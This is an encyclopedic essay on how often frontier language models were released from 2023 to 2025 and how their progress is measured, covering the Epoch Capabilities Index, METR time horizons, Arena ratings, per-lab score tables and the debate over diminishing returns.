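# Release cadence and incremental improvement in frontier language models, 2023 to 2025

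## Models, versions and the ways progress is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available when it comes out. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Over that period, OpenAI, its main rivals Google and Anthropic, and some smaller developers (the "labs") went from rare, large launches to new models every few weeks, most only slightly better than the last. Release cadence is how often one lab, or the whole field, releases new models.

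Observers have interpreted this record in three ways. Some took the small steps as a sign of diminishing returns. Others thought that progress was as fast as before, or faster, and that the labs were releasing it in smaller pieces. A third group attributed the cadence to competition, because rivals soon match each model and a lab must keep releasing new ones to keep its position, a situation often called a treadmill. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using different units, or the same phrase for different things.

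### How labs make a model

The development of GPT-4.5, for example, which OpenAI released in February 2025, began with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Engineers track the model's average error on text it has not seen, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity; lower is better. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a passage but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the base model into a product. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used across all these stages.

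With GPT-4.5, OpenAI sought improvement mainly through a bigger pretraining run. Fortune (2025) described it as the last OpenAI model to rely on increasing model size and training data. In September 2024, OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that GPT-4.5 answered immediately and had more knowledge of the world, while o1 could spend several minutes on a question. He preferred GPT-4.5 for creative writing. OpenAI expected the two approaches to complement each other.

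New methods for training reasoning models made post-training a better use of money relative to pretraining. Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the shift with round numbers: about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training for GPT-4.5. With the new methods, labs could get similar performance from the same $2 million of post-training and only $20 million of pretraining. This tenfold saving in pretraining is Epoch AI's rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

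### What a version number means

For years, OpenAI's version numbers tracked training compute. Each whole-number generation of GPT used roughly 100 times more than the one before, and a half step stood for about ten times more. Mark Chen told Kantrowitz that the name GPT-4.5 marked the next order of magnitude in compute, comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI judged that it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model and, with Anthropic ahead in coding, had no time to do the same at full size. This estimate covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI had said in a February roadmap, which Thompson reproduces, that GPT-5 would be a system combining the GPT line with the reasoning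 line, so the name was not a good reason to expect a hundredfold scale-up.

A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than in March. Careful comparisons therefore use dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0314, which the vendor promises not to change.

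### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If model names are a poor guide to progress, the obvious alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. A benchmark is informative only while models score in the middle of its range. It is saturated once scores are too close to the maximum to separate models, and if it is too hard, weak models of differing ability all score zero. Epoch AI points out that models do not stay in the middle range for long.

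The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model one number for capability, and every benchmark one number for difficulty and another for slope. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the known results at once; in the original paper these were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Overlap makes it work. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. The medium test ties the other two together, and the old and new models land on one scale although they shared only a single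 exam.

How large an improvement looks depends on the benchmark's slope, so a lab could truthfully advertise a larger or smaller gain by choosing which benchmark to cite. In Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult benchmarks, raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 increases its expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

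The equation does not fix the scale's zero point or the size of a point. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore set the scale using two familiar models, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point is one twentieth of the gap between them, and the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is "15% better". On the paper's raw scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65.

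Differences in score show that model names only loosely follow the size of an improvement. Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two models, released in June and October 2024. Ho and colleagues put them at 1.81 and 1.97 on the raw scale, about the same gain as from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-4o (1.77), for which OpenAI used a new name and held a launch event.

The index has weaknesses. Epoch AI intends ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the choice of S-shaped curve. The essay *General capability* compares this to the spacing of IQ scores, which also follows from modelling assumptions. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. And because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new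 results arrive, an old model's score can shift slightly even though the model has not changed.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models in an easily understood unit, the time a task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained tasks, and times them. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

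GPT-5's two-hour figure describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance at each two-hour task. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

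METR's time horizon is much more reliable for measuring trends than for measuring single models. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This makes small releases hard to assess, because a 10% or 20% improvement over the previous model falls within the error bars.

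Charts of the time horizon also look far more dramatic than charts of the ECI, largely because of their units. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, if a lab's models gained 10 points a year, they would form a straight line on the ECI chart while their time horizon quadrupled annually. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

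Models have since become too capable for the original tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not use those tasks to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For one added task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful.

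### The Arena rating

Unlike those two measures, Arena, a public website, collects users' opinions. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose paired comparison because thousands of strangers would never agree on how to score answers out of ten, but each can say which of two answers is better.

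The rating comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from the 1950s. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the ECI, with a rival model in the place of the benchmark: the chance that users prefer one model depends only on the difference between the two ratings. In an example from mid-2025 in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1124 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1061. On the usual scaling for such ratings, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, users would choose the leader over the tenth model about 59 times in 100. (Labs can also game the ranking, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues.)

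The rating depends only on differences between models, so it does not measure whether people are satisfied. Chen and colleagues studied satisfaction using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that came up often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Yet when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. The models on the site also improved over this period. An average model from August 2024 should have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, but the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A user's impression that models are not improving is therefore weak evidence that they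 aren't.

### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

The phrase "incremental improvement" covers at least four claims: that each release brings a smaller gain than the last, that each year does, that each additional unit of compute or money does, and that new models perform worse than the known scaling curve predicts. Some of these claims can be true while others are false.

A lab can improve its models less with each release and still make faster progress over a year. Suppose one lab releases a model every January, each 6 ECI points better than the last, while a second lab releases one every two months, each 2 points better. The second lab's customers see a third as much improvement at each launch and may well conclude that the technology is stalling, but its six launches a year add up to 12 points, twice the first lab's pace. If the second lab also spends five times as much as the first,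 it makes less than half as much progress per dollar.

Diminishing returns on compute are not new. In November 2024, after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model (later GPT-4.5) had missed its targets, the economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib that someone who has absorbed ten good economics books will not learn ten times as much from a hundred more. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that everyone in the field already knew this: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." The scaling laws that labs used to plan their models predict pretraining loss from compute and data, and they already include diminishing returns. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that the straight lines on scaling charts look healthy partly because of how the axes are drawn. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*,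 Lu (2026) treats diminishing returns as a growing cost that labs can keep covering only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep getting more efficient.

A shortfall against the scaling curve would be news, and *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short note on Gwern's website, uses "diminishing returns" only for that. The rumours of late 2024 were too vague to settle whether such a shortfall had occurred. Gwern listed the possibilities on Econlib. The training run might have failed, or the model might have learned to predict text less well than expected. It might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, which would make modest gains unsurprising. Or it might have predicted text as well as planned without doing better on benchmarks, or done better on benchmarks without impressing users. Some of these would be bad news for further progress, others much less so.

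When GPT-4.5 came out, Kantrowitz asked Mark Chen whether returns were tailing off. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen said, explaining that the model had performed as OpenAI projected for the next order of magnitude. He was denying that the model had fallen short of the curve, which is compatible with each further step costing ten times as much as the one before.

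## What the labs released from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no rival released a model that matched it on the ECI before the end of the year. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together averaged a launch every two weeks. Some of these launches were large advances, but many were revisions, smaller versions or slower settings of a model that customers already had.

The scores below, rounded to one decimal place, come from the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, as do most of the dates. These dates are less certain than they look. Many mark when a model reached the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses it, which can be months after the announcement. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. For Grok-3 mini, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI's tables contain three different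 dates, in February, April and June 2025. Some launches are missing because Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The first Claude, released the same day as GPT-4, does not appear.

### OpenAI

GPT-4 scored 126.2. OpenAI revised it repeatedly over the next twenty months, with little effect on the index. A June 2023 version scored 121.9, and the first GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, scored 126.0. A newer GPT-4 Turbo reached 127.6 in April 2024, and GPT-4o reached 128.8 in May. The last GPT-4o revision of the year, in November, scored 129.4, about three points above the original GPT-4.

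The reasoning models improved much faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, which scored 135.8, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored slightly higher, at 136.6. The full o1 followed in December and scored 142.7, 13 points above a GPT-4o version released less than a month earlier.

For the next eight months OpenAI sold both lines. It released o3-mini in January 2025 (141.5), GPT-4.5 in February (137.6) and GPT-4.1 on 14 April (137.5). o3 (147.1) and o4-mini (146.4) followed two days later, and o3-pro (147.5) in June. The names became hard to follow, since GPT-4.1 was newer than GPT-4.5 and scored about the same, and o4-mini scored slightly below o3.

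OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them based on the conversation. In ChatGPT, it replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini as the default. Its score of 150.0 was 24 points above GPT-4's but only 3 above that of o3, which customers had been using for less than four months. For users who had stayed with GPT-4o, the increase was about 20 points.

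OpenAI also reported improvements that the index does not measure directly. In the company's own tests, GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed o3 while writing 50 to 80% less text, and its answers to typical ChatGPT requests were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error.

GPT-5.1 came out on 13 November and scored 149.6, slightly less than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 followed four weeks later and scored 153.3, while its Pro version scored 155.1.

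### Google

Google started well behind OpenAI. Its PaLM 2 scored 114.7 in May 2023, and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.9 in December, nine points below GPT-4's score from nine months earlier.

Gemini 1.5 followed on 15 February 2024. Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, thought its most important feature was how much text it could take in at once: about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly eight times as much as GPT-4 Turbo. Epoch AI scored the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 127.2 and the September version at 132.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash came out in December. Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster models, but this one scored 135.2, higher than the larger 1.5 Pro. A reasoning version released in January 2025 scored one point higher.

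Gemini 2.5 Pro, released at the end of March 2025, was a much bigger step. It scored 144.6, eight points above Google's previous best from ten weeks earlier. Revised versions scored 143.0 in May and 145.8 in June. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash went through four versions between April and September, scoring 140.8, 142.3, 140.5 and 143.4. Gemini 3 Pro gained seven points on 18 November, reaching 153.1, and Gemini 3 Flash followed a month later at 151.7.

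Two of Google's eleven launches in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the rise in the company's best score that year.

### Anthropic

Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 119.5 on the index, and Claude 2.1, released that November, scored 118.3. Anthropic reached GPT-4's level with Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5. Epoch AI dates Opus to 29 February 2024, while Willison dates it to 4 March. It was the largest of the three Claude 3 models, above Sonnet and Haiku. Willison wrote that people who evaluated models closely were calling it the first model to clearly beat GPT-4, though its lead on the index was 0.3 points.

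In June 2024 the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0, surpassing Opus, and the October model of the same name scored 134.3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, scored 7.5 points higher in February 2025.

After that, Anthropic's gains were smaller, but they grew with each release. Claude Opus 4 added 1.2 points to the company's best score in May, Opus 4.1 added 1.4 in August, Sonnet 4.5 added 2.5 in September, and Opus 4.5 added 3.0 in November. The gaps between releases also got shorter, from 87 days before Opus 4 to 56 days before Opus 4.5. I would not put much weight on any single gain, since the error margins of neighbouring models overlap.

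 Together, though, they add up to 8 points in nine months, well outside the margins.

### Meta, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Several smaller competitors came close to the frontier at some point. Most of them published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of many of their models, so that anyone could download and run them.

Meta came closest to the best model in July 2024, when its Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0, level with GPT-4o and one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its next major model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133.0 in April 2025. Ten days later, OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.1. The French company Mistral was also within three points of the best model in July 2024, with Mistral Large 2 (127.5), but was about 12 points behind in May 2025, with Mistral Medium 3 (135.3).

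xAI moved in the other direction. A December 2024 version of Grok-2 scored 130.8, when o1 was about to reach 142.7. Seven months later Grok 4 scored 146.9, which put it 0.6 points behind the leader, o3-pro.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 (133.1) and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 (139.7). R1 scored three points below o1, which was then five weeks old. By December 2025 DeepSeek had reached 146.5 with V3.2. Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 112.6 in September 2023 to 125.3 in June 2024 and 144.8 in July 2025. Epoch AI cautions that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, in which case these models were further behind the closed models than the difference in scores.

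### Kinds of release

Launches vary widely in how much new work they involve. At the high end, a lab pretrains a new base model, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has done this, because labs rarely disclose it. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute "speculative" and offers none for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

A lab can also apply new post-training to an existing base model. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of V3, and gained 6.6 points in under a month. It then released updated versions of V3 in March 2025 (137.1) and of R1 in May (142.0), followed by V3.2-Exp in September (145.0) and V3.2 in December. Epoch AI estimates that the May version of R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train and V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴. These similar figures are consistent with continued training of one base, but don't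 prove it. If so, one large pretraining run supported six launches in a year and a gain of 13 points.

On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, which allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same size. The version trained to reason at length scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0.

Small models, such as OpenAI's mini and nano, Google's Flash and Anthropic's Haiku, make up another large share of launches. Labs often make them by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They rarely set records, but they match earlier frontier models at a smaller size. GPT-4o mini, released sixteen months after the original GPT-4, slightly outscored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out less than five months after Claude Opus 4 and matched its score of 143.0.

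Labs also release new dated snapshots of existing models. The three 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4. Seven of Google's eleven launches in 2025 were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, including the original release of each.

Finally, a lab can sell more computation per answer. OpenAI describes GPT-5 pro as a variant of GPT-5 that thinks for longer and does some of that thinking in parallel. It scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-5 on the index. In OpenAI's own test on more than 1,000 practical questions, outside experts preferred its answers 67.8% of the time over those from GPT-5's ordinary reasoning mode, and it made 22% fewer major errors. Whether such a setting counts as a new model depends largely on naming. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 pro separately but treats the low, medium, high and extra-high effort settings of GPT-5.2 as one model with one score.

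### How many releases there were

Any count of releases depends on which of these kinds it includes. The table below includes every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google language model in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, from GPT-4 on, except open-weight models such as Google's Gemma. Models that one lab released on the same day count as one launch. The last column counts only the launches that raised the lab's own best score, including each lab's first entry.

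| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total | Days per launch | Raised the lab's best score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023, from 14 March | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 36.6 | 5 |
| 2024 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 22.9 | 11 |
| 2025 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 26 | 14.0 | 14 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 6 | 7 | 5 | 18 | 12.5 | 9 |

The three labs made ten more launches in 2025 than in 2024, but only three more that improved on the lab's own best model. Most of the increase came from small models, revisions and other releases that did not surpass that model. OpenAI's total hardly changed, while Google's nearly tripled.

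*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) uses a narrower rule, counting only flagship models, but covers seven labs: these three plus xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. As Segreto points out, the gap shrank partly because more companies entered the market. But individual labs also sped up. OpenAI's average gap fell from 103 days in 2024 to 52 in 2025, and Anthropic's from 116 to 55. Under the broad rule, which includes GPT-4o's revisions and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI released models almost as often in 2024 as in 2025.

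SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) left out point releases and minor updates. By 20 June 2026 it had counted 32 major releases: 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI and 8 from Google. Under the broad rule, the same labs had 63 releases by that date, and OpenAI had the most. SwiftAlerts describes Google as "nearly flat" through 2025, but under the broad rule Google had the most launches of the three that year.

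Neither of these narrower counts is a strong source. Both include the claim that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026 with a score of 152.6, higher than any earlier Meta model. Like the broad count, they show much more frequent releases in 2025 than in 2023, but their results for 2026 differ from it. Segreto found that the gap between releases again shrank by almost half, while under the broad rule the three largest labs sped up only slightly, from a launch every 14 days to one every 12 or 13.

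### How much each new leader gained

The number of launches doesn't measure how much the models improved, so the next table tracks the highest score on the index from GPT-4 to the end of 2025, again using the September 2026 data. Each score's interval is Epoch AI's 90% range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they anchor the scale.

| New leader | Date | ECI | 90% interval | Days since last leader | Points gained |
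|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 352 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April) | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 40 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 38 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 84 | 6.6 |
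| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 104 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 16 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 42 | 2.8 |
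| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 23 | 2.0 |

The top score rose by 29 points in 1,003 days, over thirteen steps. The median step was 2 points. The two largest, o1-mini and o1, came in the same autumn and made up 44% of the total rise. Earlier steps were about 1 point or less, and later ones ranged from 0.3 to 2.8. Gains therefore didn't shrink steadily from GPT-4 onwards, but a customer who started following releases with o1 would have seen every later leader improve by less than half as much as o1 had.

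Some of these steps depend on which release date is used. OpenAI gave subscribers to its most expensive plan access to GPT-5 Pro the day it launched GPT-5, but the 61 days in the table reflect the model's later arrival in the API. If the table used the ChatGPT launch date, GPT-5 Pro would have taken the lead on release, 2.8 points above o3-pro, and the next new leader would have come 103 days later.

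Most of the steps are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. o1-mini and o1 are the only new leaders whose intervals lie entirely above those of the models they replaced. This is a strict test, since two models can differ even when their intervals overlap, but the order of models with similar scores is often uncertain. For example, it is unclear whether Claude 3 Opus was better than GPT-4. The total gap between GPT-4 and o1-mini is much too large to be noise, even though most of the steps between them could be.

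Many releases brought no measurable gain. Claude 2.1 scored 1.2 points lower than Claude 2, and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.6 points lower than the March version. Both differences are within the margins of error, so the newer models were not necessarily worse.

GPT-5.1's individual benchmark scores are more informative than its total because it improved on GPT-5 in some abilities and stayed about the same in others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* reports that the model scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI, and 42% on chess puzzles. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* gives 10% and 36% for GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5.1 scored 24% and GPT-5 scored 25%.

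### The change of method in November 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. It now estimates a range of plausible values for each model and reports their average, which lets it state the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the change moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. That is small compared with the 29-point rise since GPT-4, but six of the thirteen steps in the table are no larger than 1.2 points.

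The clearest case is GPT-5.1, whose score rose from 149.6 to 151, level with GPT-5 Pro after rounding. Epoch AI now ranks it first at the time of its release, so GPT-5.1 failed to improve on GPT-5 only in the older data. Other scores fell. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 nano* puts that model at 139, down from 141.1 in September, and GPT-4.5 at 136, down from 137.6.

Ordinary updates can change the order too. In an earlier 2026 version of the data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5, 161.3 to 161.0. By September, before the new method was introduced, Claude Fable 5 led 162.5 to 161.7.

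Larger differences between scores are more reliable. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, for example, changed from 12 points to 14 under the new method. Bogaart and colleagues also report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra, and the five-point increase was nearly twice the largest of 2025.

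## The case that returns are diminishing

In the fifteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the best score on the ECI rose by less than four points. Several researchers and journalists concluded that the method behind GPT-4 was nearing its limits, and over the next year or so they developed the following argument. OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 mainly by making its models larger and training them on more text, and each improvement was obvious. A year after GPT-4, well-funded rivals had caught up but none had clearly passed it. The labs then trained still larger models, and the results disappointed them. They turned to post-training because the gains from extra scale no longer justified the cost. Post-training brought narrower gains, in coding for instance, and the labs marketed the resulting models as new generations.

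The computer scientist Cal Newport makes the fullest version of this case in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a New Yorker article from August 2025. He traces the belief in scale to a 2020 OpenAI paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who found that language models improved predictably as they grew. The largest models in that study had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, so labs that relied on the finding were extrapolating far beyond the sizes tested. Newport wrongly likens the curve to a hockey stick, since the scaling laws themselves predict diminishing returns. His argument depends only on gains having shrunk faster than the curve implied, or no longer justifying the expense.

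### A year at GPT-4's level

The journalist Timothy B. Lee suspected as early as December 2023 that the standard design for language models was reaching its limits. Google had just announced Gemini 1.0, he recalls in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, and its own benchmarks put the largest version, Gemini Ultra, only slightly ahead of GPT-4. Lee thought that if any company could overtake OpenAI, it was Google, so he guessed that the narrow lead reflected the limits of the design rather than mistakes by Google. He thought further progress might require significant changes to how models handle long inputs and abstract reasoning.

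By November 2024, Lee had also noticed that Anthropic had updated Claude Sonnet and Haiku but not Opus, its largest model, and that Google had updated Gemini Pro and Flash but not Ultra. One would expect this if the largest models were no longer worth their cost, although labs short of computing power might have made the same choice.

In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a quantitative case for diminishing returns in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He was responding to Ethan Mollick, a widely read writer on AI, who had claimed that the capabilities of language models double every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind this claim measures how fast researchers reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The computation needed had halved about every eight months, but that doesn't establish whether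 the best models are improving.

Marcus then plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. They jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but rose very little from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo version that OpenAI had just released. He acknowledged that a model already scoring around 85% can't gain another 30 points, so he added results from Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort words into groups. Models scored far below the 90% or so that he expected of bright humans, which left plenty of room for improvement. Scores again rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, then modestly from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Another chart showed several recent models at GPT-4's level and none decisively ahead.

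Marcus was right about those thirteen months. In Epoch AI's later data, the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.4 points above the original GPT-4. But his plots couldn't show that scaling had stopped working. That would have required testing a much larger model, and he had no evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was larger than GPT-4. He said he had always suspected it was a failed attempt at GPT-5. Lee reported a widespread belief that OpenAI's newer models were not much larger than GPT-4 and might even be smaller, in which case flat scores would be weak evidence about the effect of scale.

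### Orion, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

OpenAI trained a model code-named Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5. In May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model. On 9 November Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information reported that the improvement had been disappointing. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* (Lovely, 2024) quotes their main findings. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding, and it might cost more to run.

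Accounts of the same report differ on how early in training Orion matched GPT-4. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) put the figure at 20%, while The Batch put it at a quarter. Dataconomy inferred that the remaining 80% would add little, since models usually improve fastest early on. That inference is based on training runs in general, and it doesn't show how far the finished model fell short of what OpenAI should have expected.

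Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which described delays and disappointing results at several labs trying to outperform GPT-4. Bloomberg published a more detailed story on 13 November, available as NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance target. In late summer it was still failing coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because OpenAI didn't have enough code to train it on. Three people said that Google's next Gemini was below internal expectations. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Opus was better than the previous Opus, but by less than it should have been given its size and cost.

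The reports cited a shortage of data as one likely cause. Labs had already used most of the good text on the web, and paying experts to write more was slow and expensive. OpenAI had tried training Orion partly on text generated by other models, but employees told The Information that this made Orion too similar to those models.

All of this rested on unnamed insiders, and the three news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people. OpenAI did release Orion early the next year, as The Information and Bloomberg had said it would, and Claude 3.5 Opus had still not appeared by May 2025. It was harsh to compare Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because Orion was only a half step, with about ten times GPT-4's compute. Bloomberg's sources more fairly compared it with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Lee also puts at about tenfold, and Orion's improvement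 was still smaller. This comparison and Anthropic's disappointment with Opus are the best evidence in the reports that scale was bringing smaller gains than before. The rest is compatible with the scaling laws still holding.

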